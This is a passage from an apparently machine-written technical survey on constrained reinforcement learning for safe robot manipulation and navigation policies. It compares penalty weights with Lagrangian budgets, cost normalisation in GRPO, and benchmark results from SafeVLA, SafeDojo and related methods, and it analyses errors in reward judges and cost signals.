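On SafeLIBERO, RL with a success-only reward left about a quarter of Level I successes unsafe, because the reward did not distinguish successes with collisions from those without. Adding a safety cost makes that distinction, but the developer then has to decide how much task success to give up to avoid a collision. The developer can either fix the penalty weight on each unit of cost, or set a limit on the average cost and let the training algorithm find the weight.

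### A price or a limit

With a fixed penalty, training maximises

J_r(π) − w J_c(π)

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total safety cost, and w is a weight that the developer chooses in advance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) poses a different problem:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ b

The cost budget b is the largest average cost that the developer will accept. The usual solution method turns the limit back into a price, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and adjusts it during training:

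max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − b))

The program improves the policy for the current multiplier λ, measures the average cost and updates λ with step size α. In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.035 and the navigation budget to about 2.3. An average cost of 12 then raises λ by 0.34 in one update, and an average cost of 1.3 lowers it by 0.035.

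For any fixed λ, the two objectives have the same best policy when w = λ, because λb is a constant. A developer who guessed the right weight could therefore do without the multiplier, but guessing is hard because the right weight depends on the task and on how often the current policy collides. A budget is also easier to interpret, since a robot's owner can understand "at most 2.3 unsafe steps per attempt" but not "a weight of 0.3".

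The drawback of the budget is that it permits some collisions. Once the average cost falls below b, the multiplier shrinks and can reach zero, at which point training reinforces a success that involved scraping as much as a clean one. A fixed penalty keeps discouraging collisions even when they are rare.

### The four rollouts with a cost

In the earlier group of four attempts at the cup task, the two rollouts with unsafe contact now have a cost of 1 and the other two a cost of 0. GRPO can normalise costs within the group just as it normalises rewards. The combined advantage is then the reward advantage minus the multiplier λ times the cost advantage.

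| Rollout | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined, λ = 0.5 | Combined, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +1 | −1 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Scraping success | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Harmless stall | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Crash | −1 | +1 | −1.5 | −3 |

With λ = 0.5, training reinforces the scrape, but only a third as strongly as the clean success. With λ = 2, training discourages the scrape but reinforces the stall. Both effects switch direction at λ = 1, so in this group any multiplier that discourages the scrape also reinforces the stall.

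That matters little as long as the group contains a clean success, which always has the highest advantage. But if the policy has never found the way around the glasses, a group might consist of two scraping successes and two stalls. The robot then learns to stall if the multiplier is above 1 and to scrape if it is below 1.

### Why reward and cost need separate normalisation

It would be simpler to subtract the weighted cost from the reward first and normalise the result. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this changes the weights. When the program normalises the combined signal, the effective weight on cost k becomes

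λₖ × σₖ / σ_S

where σₖ is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ_S is the standard deviation of the combined signal. A cost that varies a lot gets more weight than the multiplier specifies, and one that varies little gets less.

In the four-rollout example, the reward and the cost vary equally, so the order of operations affects only the size of the update. The result is different if the program counts every time step of contact. In the next table, the scrape lasts 10 steps, the crash lasts 50, and λ is 0.5.

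| Rollout | Reward | Cost | Combined, then normalised | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 1 | 0 | +0.76 | +1.36 |
| Scraping success | 1 | 10 | +0.28 | +1.12 |
| Harmless stall | 0 | 0 | +0.66 | −0.64 |
| Crash | 0 | 50 | −1.70 | −1.85 |

Combining the reward and cost first makes the stall more attractive than the scraping success, although a multiplier of 0.5 should favor the scraping success. The cost outweighs the reward because its standard deviation is about 41 times as large.

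The shared denominator σ_S also causes a problem when there are several constraints. It depends on all the multipliers and costs, so raising the multiplier for one rule also changes the effective weight on the reward and on every other rule. Girgis and colleagues make their weights add up to 1, so raising one weight already means lowering at least one other. With separate normalisation, this is the only way the weights affect each other.

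Separate normalisation also discards information about severity. A group with costs of 0, 1, 0 and 1 produces the same cost advantages as one with costs of 0, 50, 0 and 50. The multiplier update still uses the raw costs, so a run of severe groups will raise λ. Within one update, however, a group of light touches has as much weight as a group of long collisions. Separate normalisation does penalise isolated violations heavily. If one rollout in 16 breaks a rule, its cost advantage is +3.9.

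Girgis and colleagues tested both versions on a small grid world, on driving and on school mathematics, but not on a robot arm. In the grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery at rates of no more than 1% each. Combining before normalising pushed both rates almost to zero and held them there, even with small multipliers. Normalising separately let the rates rise towards 1% and made learning steadier across five seeds. Someone who cares only about safety might prefer the near-zero rates, but the developer had not asked for them and could not control them.

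In driving, the distortion made the policy less safe. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model already trained to drive with SFT, and the constraints required it to obey each of three rules in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on difficult real scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on drivable area | Progress score | Overall score |
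|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

All four fixed-weight runs made faster progress than the SFT model but collided and left the drivable area more often. When the program combined the signals before normalising them, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy never reached the target and for a long time kept gaining progress instead. When the program normalised the signals separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps.

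Neither version of Constrained GRPO met the 99% target on collisions or on the drivable area in these scenes. PPO with a multiplier had fewer collisions than both and a slightly better overall score on a second set of synthetic scenes. The evidence for separate normalisation is therefore good within GRPO, but it does not show that GRPO is the best constrained method.

### SafeVLA's constrained policy

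SafeVLA uses PPO rather than GRPO. It estimates one advantage for reward and another for cost at each step, and in effect trains on

(Aʳ − λAᶜ) / (1 + λ)

The division stops the updates from growing as the multiplier rises. Zhang and colleagues set each budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, the success-only RL method, reached by the end of training. They also trained FLaRe-RS, a version of FLaRe that subtracts safety costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. All three methods started from the same imitation policy.

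| Task | Method | Success rate | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | FLaRe | 0.822 | 12.36 |
| Navigation | FLaRe-RS | 0.750 | 4.76 |
| Navigation | SafeVLA | 0.865 | 1.85 |
| Pick-up | FLaRe | 0.912 | 7.08 |
| Pick-up | FLaRe-RS | 0.918 | 7.50 |
| Pick-up | SafeVLA | 0.928 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | FLaRe | 0.605 | 43.36 |
| Fetch | FLaRe-RS | 0.450 | 18.19 |
| Fetch | SafeVLA | 0.637 | 8.08 |

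In fetch, the fixed penalty reduced cost by 58% but also lowered success by 15.5 percentage points, a drop that chance would not easily explain in 172 scenes. In pick-up, the penalty did not help. An adaptive multiplier should fix both problems.

The constrained policy had a much lower cost in all three tasks. Its success rates were 2 to 4 points higher than FLaRe's, but with 171 to 200 scenes per task, gaps that small could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the constraint did not reduce success, though only weak evidence that it improved it.

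The headline 83.58% reduction in cost matches the total over the three tasks, which falls from 62.80 to 10.31. Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's total, so it dominates the result. Cost falls by 85% in navigation, 95% in pick-up and 81% in fetch, though the fetch figure depends on which of two published costs, 8.08 or 8.98, is right. If the budget for fetch was 20% of FLaRe's test cost, or 8.67, only the lower cost meets it.

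### One budget for five hazards

Zhang and colleagues' objective has a separate multiplier for each constraint, but their update rule adds up all the costs and applies one multiplier to the total. The policy can then meet the budget mainly by reducing the costs that are easiest to reduce. The breakdown for navigation shows the results.

| Hazard | SPOC (imitation) | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
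| Corners | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spots | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Fragile items | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Precarious objects | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |

Every cost fell by at least 70% compared with SPOC, the imitation policy. Compared with FLaRe, four costs fell, but contact with dangerous equipment tripled, from about 4 contacts to 13 in 200 rollouts. These counts are so small that a few unlucky rollouts could account for the difference. Even if the increase were real, it would barely change the total cost, though a person would probably accept many bumps against a door frame to avoid one touch of a lit stove. Separate budgets would prevent a policy from offsetting more dangerous contacts with fewer minor ones, but they would add more multipliers to tune.

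Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned more than the five rules. They asked GPT-4 to look through unsafe behaviour and propose new categories, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. The total cost in five such categories was 11.14 for FLaRe and 0.53 for SafeVLA. The new categories are not very independent of the original rules, which already flagged 95% to 100% of the same violations.

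### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions with a range of fixed weights, to test whether the constrained policy did better because its weight was adjusted or just because its average weight was better. No fixed-weight version that stayed within the cost limit succeeded as often as the adaptive one. The multiplier started at 0.001 and rose quickly. Cost fell below the limit within about the first million of the 15 million navigation steps and stayed there, so most of the training went into raising success within the limit.

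They also tested navigation budgets of 10%, 20% and 50% of FLaRe's final training cost of 11.6, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 5.8. Tighter budgets produced lower costs, as expected. They chose 20% because the tightest budget may have reduced success slightly.

The rule for updating the multiplier affected both cost and success in some tasks. An augmented Lagrangian, which adds a further penalty for exceeding the budget, had a navigation cost of 3.33, above the budget. A PID version, which also reacts to how fast the cost is changing, had a navigation cost of 1.64, but in pick-up its cost was 2.27 against SafeVLA's 0.37, and its success was 86% against 93%. All three had similar results in fetch. Each variant still had a much lower cost than FLaRe in every task, so the main finding does not depend on one update rule.

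A constraint can only act on hazards that occur in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same method in single rooms without the special hazards, navigation cost rose from 1.85 to 5.01, slightly higher than with the fixed penalty, and success fell from 0.865 to 0.645. Part of the drop in success probably comes from training in single rooms and then testing in whole houses.

### SafeDojo's constrained results

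The SafeLIBERO results allow the same comparison and include a count of safe successes, which the Safety-CHORES results lack. SafeDojo trains with constrained GRPO on rollouts from its world model and normalises reward and cost separately, following Girgis and colleagues. The cost of a rollout is the mean of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. Using only the highest values prevents a short collision from being diluted by the rest of the rollout. If the predicted probability is 1 for 16 of 240 steps and 0 for the rest, the cost is 1, whereas the mean over all steps would be 0.07.

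*SafeDojo* also reports a SafeVLA baseline, trained in the ordinary simulator from the same SFT checkpoint. The last three columns are calculated from the published per-task figures.

| Level | Method | Success | Safe success | Safe share of successes | Rollouts with a collision | Average steps in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | SFT | 52.12% | 39.00% | 74.8% | 36.1% | 18.2 |
| I | SafeVLA | 54.25% | 45.00% | 82.9% | 28.8% | 16.1 |
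| I | SafeDojo | 64.50% | 53.25% | 82.6% | 27.3% | 10.6 |
| II | SFT | 52.12% | 43.38% | 83.2% | 29.4% | 13.3 |
| II | SafeVLA | 56.50% | 49.50% | 87.6% | 24.1% | 13.4 |
| II | SafeDojo | 57.00% | 49.62% | 87.1% | 26.3% | 11.2 |

On Level I, about 74% of successes were safe for every success-only method, compared with about 83% for both constrained ones. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a safety cost changes how a robot completes its tasks, not only how many it completes. WMPO is the closest comparison to SafeDojo because it also trains one policy per task in a world model. SafeDojo succeeded in 516 of 800 rollouts, and 90 of those successes were unsafe. WMPO had 485 successes, of which 126 were unsafe.

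The two constrained methods have the same safe share, so SafeDojo's lead of 8.25 points in safe success comes from completing more tasks. But SafeDojo did shorten contacts, which SafeVLA hardly did. On Level II, where the obstacle positions were new to both methods, their safe success rates differ by one rollout. SafeVLA collided in fewer rollouts there than the SFT policy but spent as long in contact, so its collisions lasted longer.

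The improvement was also uneven. In the Long suite at Level I, SafeDojo matched the SFT policy, with 45% success and 34% safe success. SafeVLA fell to 38% and 31%, though with 200 rollouts the drop could be due to chance.

On the physical Franka arms with a box in the way, 18 of SafeVLA's 20 successes were safe, as were 35 of SafeDojo's 38. For the three success-only methods, 33% to 39% of successes were safe. In the two stacking tasks, those methods touched the box in 17 of their 19 successes, while SafeDojo completed 12 of 20 attempts, 10 of them safely. The samples are small, and unequal adaptation to the real arms may again explain some of the gap.

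### The starting price still matters

SafeDojo's ablations cover one task, moving a bowl from between a small dish and a plate.

| Version | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, initial multiplier 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| Multiplier fixed | 68% | 46% |
| Unconstrained optimisation | 40% | 34% |
| No task reward | 3% | 3% |

Without the task reward, the robot learned to avoid collisions by achieving almost nothing. Adapting the multiplier changed safe success by only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so this test does not replicate Zhang and colleagues' finding that an adaptive weight beats a fixed one.

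The multiplier's initial value made a larger difference. Starting at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 gave safe success rates of 38%, 58%, 48% and 26%. The initial value matters because each update can lower the multiplier by at most 0.01, given a cost between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. *SafeDojo* uses only 20 to 100 updates, and after 20, a multiplier that started at 0.6 is still at least 0.4. SafeVLA's settings imply more than 3,000 updates in navigation, which leaves far more time to correct a poor initial value.

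A high starting penalty did not make the successes safer. With an initial value of 0.6, 72% of successes were safe, compared with 78% at 0.2. The higher penalty mainly stopped the robot from completing the task.

### What an average budget permits

Both methods limit only the average cost. With a budget of 2.3, a navigation policy could scrape against a wall for all 600 steps of one rollout without raising the multiplier, if the next 260 rollouts incurred no cost.

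SafeDojo's cost cannot exceed 1 per rollout, but a budget of 0.2 still allows a collision that is both certain and sustained in one rollout out of five. At the selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the Level I policies collided in 27% of test rollouts. *SafeDojo* notes that meeting the budget on predicted cost does not show that the deployed policy meets the original constraint.

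Discounting weakens the limit further, because the constraint as Zhang and colleagues write it gives less weight to later costs. With their discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

In practice, SafeVLA's worst rollouts improved more than its average. Zhang and colleagues report that no rollout had a cost above 10, which presumably refers to navigation, since the average in fetch was already about 8. The objective did not require this improvement, and they name conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst few per cent of rollouts, as a possible remedy. If 99 rollouts have zero cost and one has a cost of 230, the mean is 2.3, but the average of the worst 5% is 46, so a budget on CVaR would catch the outlier. CVaR is hard to estimate, however, because SafeVLA runs 32 environments at a time, and the worst 5% of 32 rollouts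 is fewer than two.

### Ranking rollouts instead of pricing them

An earlier approach avoids putting a cost directly into an RL update. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, had OpenVLA attempt tasks, ranked its rollouts, and trained it to prefer the better ones. The method sits between SFT and RL, since it learns from the policy's own attempts, including failures, but through comparisons rather than advantages. For a preferred rollout τ⁺ and a rejected one τ⁻ from the same starting state, its whole-rollout version of the DPO loss is

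L = −log σ( β [ log π(τ⁺)/π_ref(τ⁺) − log π(τ⁻)/π_ref(τ⁻) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function, π_ref is the SFT policy, and β sets how strongly training responds to the difference.

The method accounts for safety when it ranks rollouts. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and marks key points in the scene, and a language model writes cost functions for each stage, such as one based on distance from an obstacle. Each rollout's score is a weighted sum of a reward computed from those costs, task success, and how likely the policy already was to produce the rollout. The method pairs the highest-scoring rollouts with the lowest-scoring ones and repeats the process with the updated policy. Changing the cost thresholds produces versions of the policy that favour safety, speed or task completion.

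| Version | Collisions, real | Success, real | Collisions, simulated | Success, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.3% | 34.6% | 66.5% | 27.5% |
| Safety | 29.8% | 54.3% | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| Speed | 58.5% | 51.7% | 57.5% | 38.5% |
| Task completion | 38.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 42.5% |

The published 37.44% reduction in collisions is the mean of two relative reductions, 44% on the real robot and 31% in simulation. Some of the reduction came with better task performance in general. On the real robot, the task-completion version achieved more than half the safety version's reduction, although its ranking may also have given some weight to collisions. The speed version, also on the real robot, collided more often than the SFT policy, which fits the earlier argument that pressure to finish sooner can favour risky shortcuts.

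The weighted score still applies a fixed penalty to collisions, but before training instead of during it. If the weight on collisions is low, a rollout that scrapes something but completes the task outranks one that stalls harmlessly, and the policy learns to prefer the scrape. Training also has no budget that defines when the collision rate is low enough, and the safety version still collided in 30% to 46% of rollouts. Fan and colleagues' preference pairs avoid the ranking problem because both rollouts in a pair complete the task and only one is safe.

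### Letting the user set the weights

The right balance may depend on the job. Yang, Wu and Jing (2026), in *MO-VLA*, train one policy that accepts the weights as an input. It receives a reward for efficiency and another for safety, and training maximises

w₁ r_efficiency + w₂ r_safety, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The program varies the weights between training episodes, so the policy learns a different style of movement for each setting. At deployment, a language model translates the user's words into weights. For example, "Open the drawer carefully" might become weights of 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety.

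To keep the skills learned by imitation, Yang and colleagues freeze the vision-language model during RL and penalise actions that differ from those of the imitation policy. The weights scale and shift the internal features of the smaller network that produces the actions.

"Safety" here means only low energy use and smooth motion. The reward has no term for collisions, so an arm that slid slowly and smoothly through a row of glasses would score well. Gentle motion may reduce the force of an impact, but the reward does not measure that either. Even if a collision penalty were added, adjustable weights would make it only a preference, and a user in a hurry could reduce the safety weight to almost zero unless the developer also imposed a limit.

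### When safety and success conflict

Raising reward conflicts with limiting cost when the update that would raise expected reward would also raise expected cost. *CAPO* (Liu, Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) estimates whether the two conflict before each update and shortens the step if they do. In a simple simulated task in which a dot had to reach goals and avoid marked areas, this method exceeded the cost limit less often than an older constrained method but also earned less reward.

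On a robot arm, safety and task success often go together because collisions cause failures. *SafeDojo* notes that contact with an obstacle can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target out of place. In the Object suite at Level I, SafeDojo raised success from 50.5% to 73.5% and safe success from 26% to 49%. A safety cost can help with the task because it marks the moment of contact, whereas the task reward may not reflect the problem until much later.

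Safety and task success diverge when contact doesn't prevent success or when the safe route is harder. For example, a robot can scrape a glass and still get the cup into the drawer. In driving, the constrained policies that obeyed the rules most often also made the least progress. Training can also create a conflict if the cost budget is too tight, or if the cost multiplier is high before the policy has found any way to succeed safely.

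The quality of the starting policy also matters. GRAPE's safety version had fewer collisions and a higher success rate than the SFT policy. Compared with GRAPE's task-completion version, its collision rate was 9 to 14 points lower, but its success rate was also 4 to 6 points lower. A weak starting policy can improve on both measures at once, so the trade-off between safety and success appears only in comparison with another policy trained equally hard for success alone.

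## Errors and gaps in reward and cost signals

Constrained RL can balance task reward against safety cost only if both signals accurately reflect what happened. Training reinforces a failed attempt if the reward marks it as a success, and the cost budget does not limit any kind of damage that no cost covers.

### Where the task reward comes from

In simulation, a program can read the exact position of every object, so it rarely mistakes a failure for a success. It can still reward the wrong behaviour, because it checks only the conditions that a developer wrote down. In one of Tayal and Nambi's tests, a simulated wheeled robot has to come within 0.5 metres of a coloured ball. The reward at each step is

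rₜ = 2(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(1 − |Δθₜ| / π) + 0.1 exp(−dₜ / 0.5) + 5 × [dₜ < 0.5]

Here dₜ is the distance to the ball in metres and Δθₜ is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to the ball. The last term is a bonus of 5 for arriving, which ends the rollout. Together, these terms can reward a robot for stopping short of the ball, though each is reasonable alone. A robot that stops just outside the 0.5-metre line and faces the ball earns about 0.087 per step. Without discounting, waiting there for 60 of the 100 allowed steps earns more than arriving at once. This result comes from the formula, not from observed behaviour, and discounting would weaken the incentive.

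A physical robot has no simulator state to read, so developers need another way to detect success. Some write a rule for the camera image, such as tracking coloured pixels in the area where the object should end up. Others train a success classifier on labelled examples, or use a vision-language model to check whether a video shows the finished task. RL inside a world model often needs such a success detector too, and then errors can come from either the detector or the world model. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup stays upright, even a perfect detector will score the rollout as a success.

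### A judge that rewards picking up

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model as the only source of reward for a simulated arm that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy did not complete the task in any of five training runs. The vision-language model often labelled the task complete when the arm had only picked up the nut, and it sometimes labelled a correct assembly as a failure. The policy learned to collect the reward without assembling anything, which is reward hacking.

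False positives would do much less harm if they were spread evenly over all failures. Suppose the judge rewards a share p of true successes and a share q of failures, and the policy's true success rate is s. The average reward is then

q + s(p − q)

If every kind of failure earns the reward with the same probability q, and success earns it with a higher probability p, the policy can raise its average reward only by succeeding more often. The errors slow learning but do not change which policy is best. Reward hacking becomes likely when an easy failure, such as lifting the nut, earns the reward much more often than other failures do.

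False positives also do more harm when real successes are rare. On clips from demonstrations of another task, picking and placing a can, the judge accepted every complete clip and 26.1% of the incomplete ones. At those error rates, 79% of rewards would go to real successes if the policy succeeded in half its rollouts, but only 17% would if it succeeded in 5% of them. Thorough imitation before RL raises the success rate and so reduces the harm from an unreliable judge.

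Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before RL begins and leaves the judge's weights alone. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, a demonstration and examples of the judge's mistakes, and proposes new wording. A program tests the wording on clips that run from the start of a demonstration to each of its steps. An 80-step demonstration supplies 80 clips this way, most of which show an unfinished task. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

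true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

and repeats the process for 100 rounds. The table gives the result for the can task, which used three demonstrations. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Measure | Original instruction | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete clips labelled as successes | 100% | 68.8% |
| Incomplete clips labelled as successes | 26.1% | 0% |
| Score | 0.749 | 1.007 |

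The optimised judge misses almost a third of the complete clips, which Gumbsch and colleagues accept in order to avoid false positives. Because true positives carry little weight in the score, an instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1.000, almost as much as the best one, and would leave RL with no reward. They therefore run the search ten times, with different starting points and two models proposing instructions, and use the instruction with the highest score.

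Policies trained with the optimised instructions completed up to 40% more of the simulated tasks, and on one task performed nearly as well as policies trained with the simulator's exact reward. On a physical Franka arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and about the same as with a hand-written success check. These policies were not VLAs, but a VLA trained with the same judge could exploit the same errors.

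The zero false-positive rate probably overstates the new judge's reliability. It was measured on the same three demonstrations used to select the instruction, and every incomplete clip shows the early part of a correct attempt. None shows a can lying beside its target, a failure that a practising robot will often produce. The better training results suggest that the instruction's wording also helped with some of these failures. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could stop working if the visual conditions change.

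More accurate success labels do not necessarily make the robot safer. One optimised instruction for the judge was to ignore slight rotation or minor misalignment. This helps the judge recognise real successes, but a slight misalignment can be dangerous when the object is a pan of hot oil at the edge of a stove.

### What the same errors do to SFT

SFT on human demonstrations needs no automatic judge, but SFT is vulnerable to a judge's errors when developers use one to select the robot's own rollouts for imitation, as in *World-Gymnast*'s SFT baseline. If a fifth of the selected rollouts are failures that the judge marked as successes, they will make up roughly a fifth of what the policy learns from.

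RL can amplify a judge's errors. If all four rollouts in a group fail, a correct judge gives each a reward of zero, and GRPO leaves the policy unchanged. If the judge wrongly rewards one of them, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The next batch will then contain more attempts like the wrongly rewarded one, and each of these can receive another false reward. Repeated rounds of self-imitation can have the same effect, but a single round of SFT cannot keep adapting to the judge's mistakes.

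### When a new strategy is a real success

With RL, a policy can also learn a way of doing the task that no demonstrator used. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025), a policy reportedly learned to push an object to its goal instead of grasping it, a behaviour called "pushcut". If the reward depends only on where the object ends up, it is the same for pushing and carrying.

Pushing an empty can across a clear table is a legitimate success, and it may be safer than carrying the can because the robot cannot drop it. Pushing a full cup, however, may spill the contents, and pushing a bowl through a row of glasses may knock them over. If either happens, the robot has broken a constraint that nobody wrote down, even though the object reached the right place. The constraint may have been left out because every demonstrator lifted the object and the problem never came up.

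The nut assembly task needed a better reward because the judge was wrong about whether the robot had completed it. A push that spills the cup usually needs a cost instead. Redefining success to require lifting would rule out the harmless push and still accept a robot that carries the cup at an angle. A cost for spills and disturbed objects would discourage the robot from pushing the full cup but still let it push the can. If the instruction was specifically to pick the object up, however, even a safe push fails the task.

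SFT on grasping demonstrations is less likely to cause this problem, because the policy will usually try to grasp and so tends to meet any unstated constraints that grasping meets. It is also less likely to discover that pushing would be better. Before accepting a new strategy from RL, a developer could test it in pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the suspected constraint applies, such as one with a full cup and one with an empty cup.

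### How SafeVLA turns events into costs

Zhang and colleagues calculate SafeVLA's safety cost from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions that a program checks in the simulator. A state-action predicate concerns a single moment:

φ(s, a) = 1 if P_s(s), P_a(a) and R(s, a) are all true

The rule about dangerous equipment adds 1 to the cost at each step where the robot could interact with something like a lit stove (P_s), its action is such an interaction (P_a), and that interaction is unsafe (R).

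A trajectory predicate concerns events at different times:

ψ(τ) = 1 if events E₀, …, E_k occur in rollout τ in the specified temporal relation

The blind-spot rule, for example, applies when the robot's cameras capture a chair, the robot turns until the chair is out of view, and it then drives into the chair. The program needs the history because the final image doesn't show the chair. The program adds a cost of 1 only at the last step of the sequence.

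This timing can make it harder for RL to identify the action that caused the harm. Suppose the arm bumps a table at step 40 and a knife falls off at step 45, when the arm is doing something harmless. With SafeVLA's settings, an unexpected cost contributes 74% of its value to the advantage of an action five steps earlier, but only 5% to one 50 steps earlier. The learned cost predictor can reduce this problem if it learns to predict the fall as soon as the arm bumps the table. Zhang and colleagues name better credit assignment as future work.

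The rules in the published pseudocode also have some gaps. The rule for fragile collections groups movable objects by position and applies when the robot disturbs a dense group. It does not check what the objects are made of, so a cluster of tin cans could count while a single crystal vase would not. A collision with a sturdy, clearly visible table may add nothing to the cost signal if there is enough free floor around the table and nothing else moves, because neither the corner rule nor the blind-spot rule covers that case.

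### Training without the hazards

SafeVLA's navigation cost rose from 1.854 to 5.01 when the policy was trained in single rooms without the special hazards. The rise could come from the missing hazards or from the lack of training in whole houses, where the policy may get lost and have more time to collide with things. The result is therefore good evidence that training scenes matter, but weaker evidence about the hazards themselves. Training one policy in whole houses without the hazards, and another in single rooms with them, would help separate the two effects.

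The cost of 5.01 was still 59% lower than FLaRe's. The policy may have learned some general caution from ordinary collisions in the simple rooms, or it may have moved less. In either case, developers must think of a hazard before they can add it to the training scenes, and real homes contain many that are easy to overlook.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded scores

Zhang and colleagues made SafeVLA's costs binary, partly because the severity of a violation depends on context. Broken glassware in a laboratory, for example, can be more serious than a dropped cup at home. But a binary label gives no warning before a violation. Tayal and Nambi tried to provide such a warning by training ShieldVLA's safety critic with graded scores.

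Their scorer is Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, it rates each camera frame from 0 to 1 on five separate questions, and a program adds the ratings with these weights:

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| Is the robot moving toward an obstacle? | 4 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 |
| How hidden is the obstacle? | 2 |
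| How much room is there to manoeuvre? | 3 |

In a hypothetical frame, a robot is driving toward a nearby box but has not touched it. Severity ratings of 0.8, 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 would give a total of 9.8 out of 19. A binary collision label would be the same for this frame as for one from an empty corridor.

A logistic regression then converts the totals into a margin that is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. It needs only one label per rollout, indicating whether anything unsafe happened. This saves much labelling but treats every frame of an unsafe rollout as unsafe, including those from before the robot came near the obstacle.

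Tayal and Nambi tested whether the graded scores helped by replacing them with +1 for safe frames and −5 for collisions, leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

| Environment | Safe success, binary | Safe success, graded | Cost, binary | Cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Safety-CHORES fetch | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
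| Franka reaching | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi write that binary labels caused task performance to collapse in three of the four environments, but their table shows a large drop in only two. In TurtleBot navigation and Franka reaching, binary labels roughly halved safe success but also cut the cost by 59% and 66%, respectively. In Safety-CHORES fetch, success rate and cost were both higher with binary labels. In Safety-CHORES navigation, the success rates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

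They argue that binary labels carry no information away from the point of collision, so the critic interrupts the task too early. This explanation fits the two environments where both success and cost fell, but not the fetch task. Cost divided by the safe success rate is lower with binary labels in TurtleBot navigation and Franka reaching, and slightly lower with graded scores in the other two environments, so this ratio doesn't produce a clear winner either. The choice depends on how many extra successes would justify more contact.

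In a simple simulated car task, Tayal and Nambi also trained with the exact distance to each obstacle. This gave a safe success rate of 0.38 and a cost of 1.13, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 for the graded scores. These differences are within the variation between training runs, so errors in the scores seem to have done little harm in this task. However, the car's camera looks straight down on the scene, which makes distances easier to judge than from a robot's own viewpoint.

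### Whether the scores recognise danger

Tayal and Nambi also tested whether the scores could identify danger before contact in TurtleBot navigation. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe frame gets a more dangerous score than a randomly chosen safe one, for which guessing gives 0.5. With the original five questions, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.512 and a 2-billion-parameter version reached 0.500. Adding two questions that a larger model generated using examples of the mistakes raised the results to 0.608 and 0.550. One new question was about overlap with the obstacle, because frames taken from inside the obstacle could receive a safe score.

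Even the best of these scores only weakly indicates danger, yet the policies trained with them were safer than SafeVLA in the same environment. The policy trained with the smaller scorer had a safe success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, and the policy trained with the larger scorer had 0.54 and 6.90. SafeVLA had 0.34 and 14.6. A safer policy is therefore poor evidence that the score used to train it detects danger.

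A series of studies on simulated vehicles examined this problem more directly using CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a caption. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) claimed that images match captions about crashing more closely before a collision, and that this increase can serve as an early warning.

Their later work did not support the claim. In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether the danger score was higher when a collision was 1 to 40 steps away. The AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.45, so the score was usually lower before a collision than at other times.

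The effect on safety was also inconsistent. They trained driving policies with and without the CLIP signals on three settings of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table gives the share of test rollouts with a catastrophe, defined as a cost more than four times the budget.

| Setting | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

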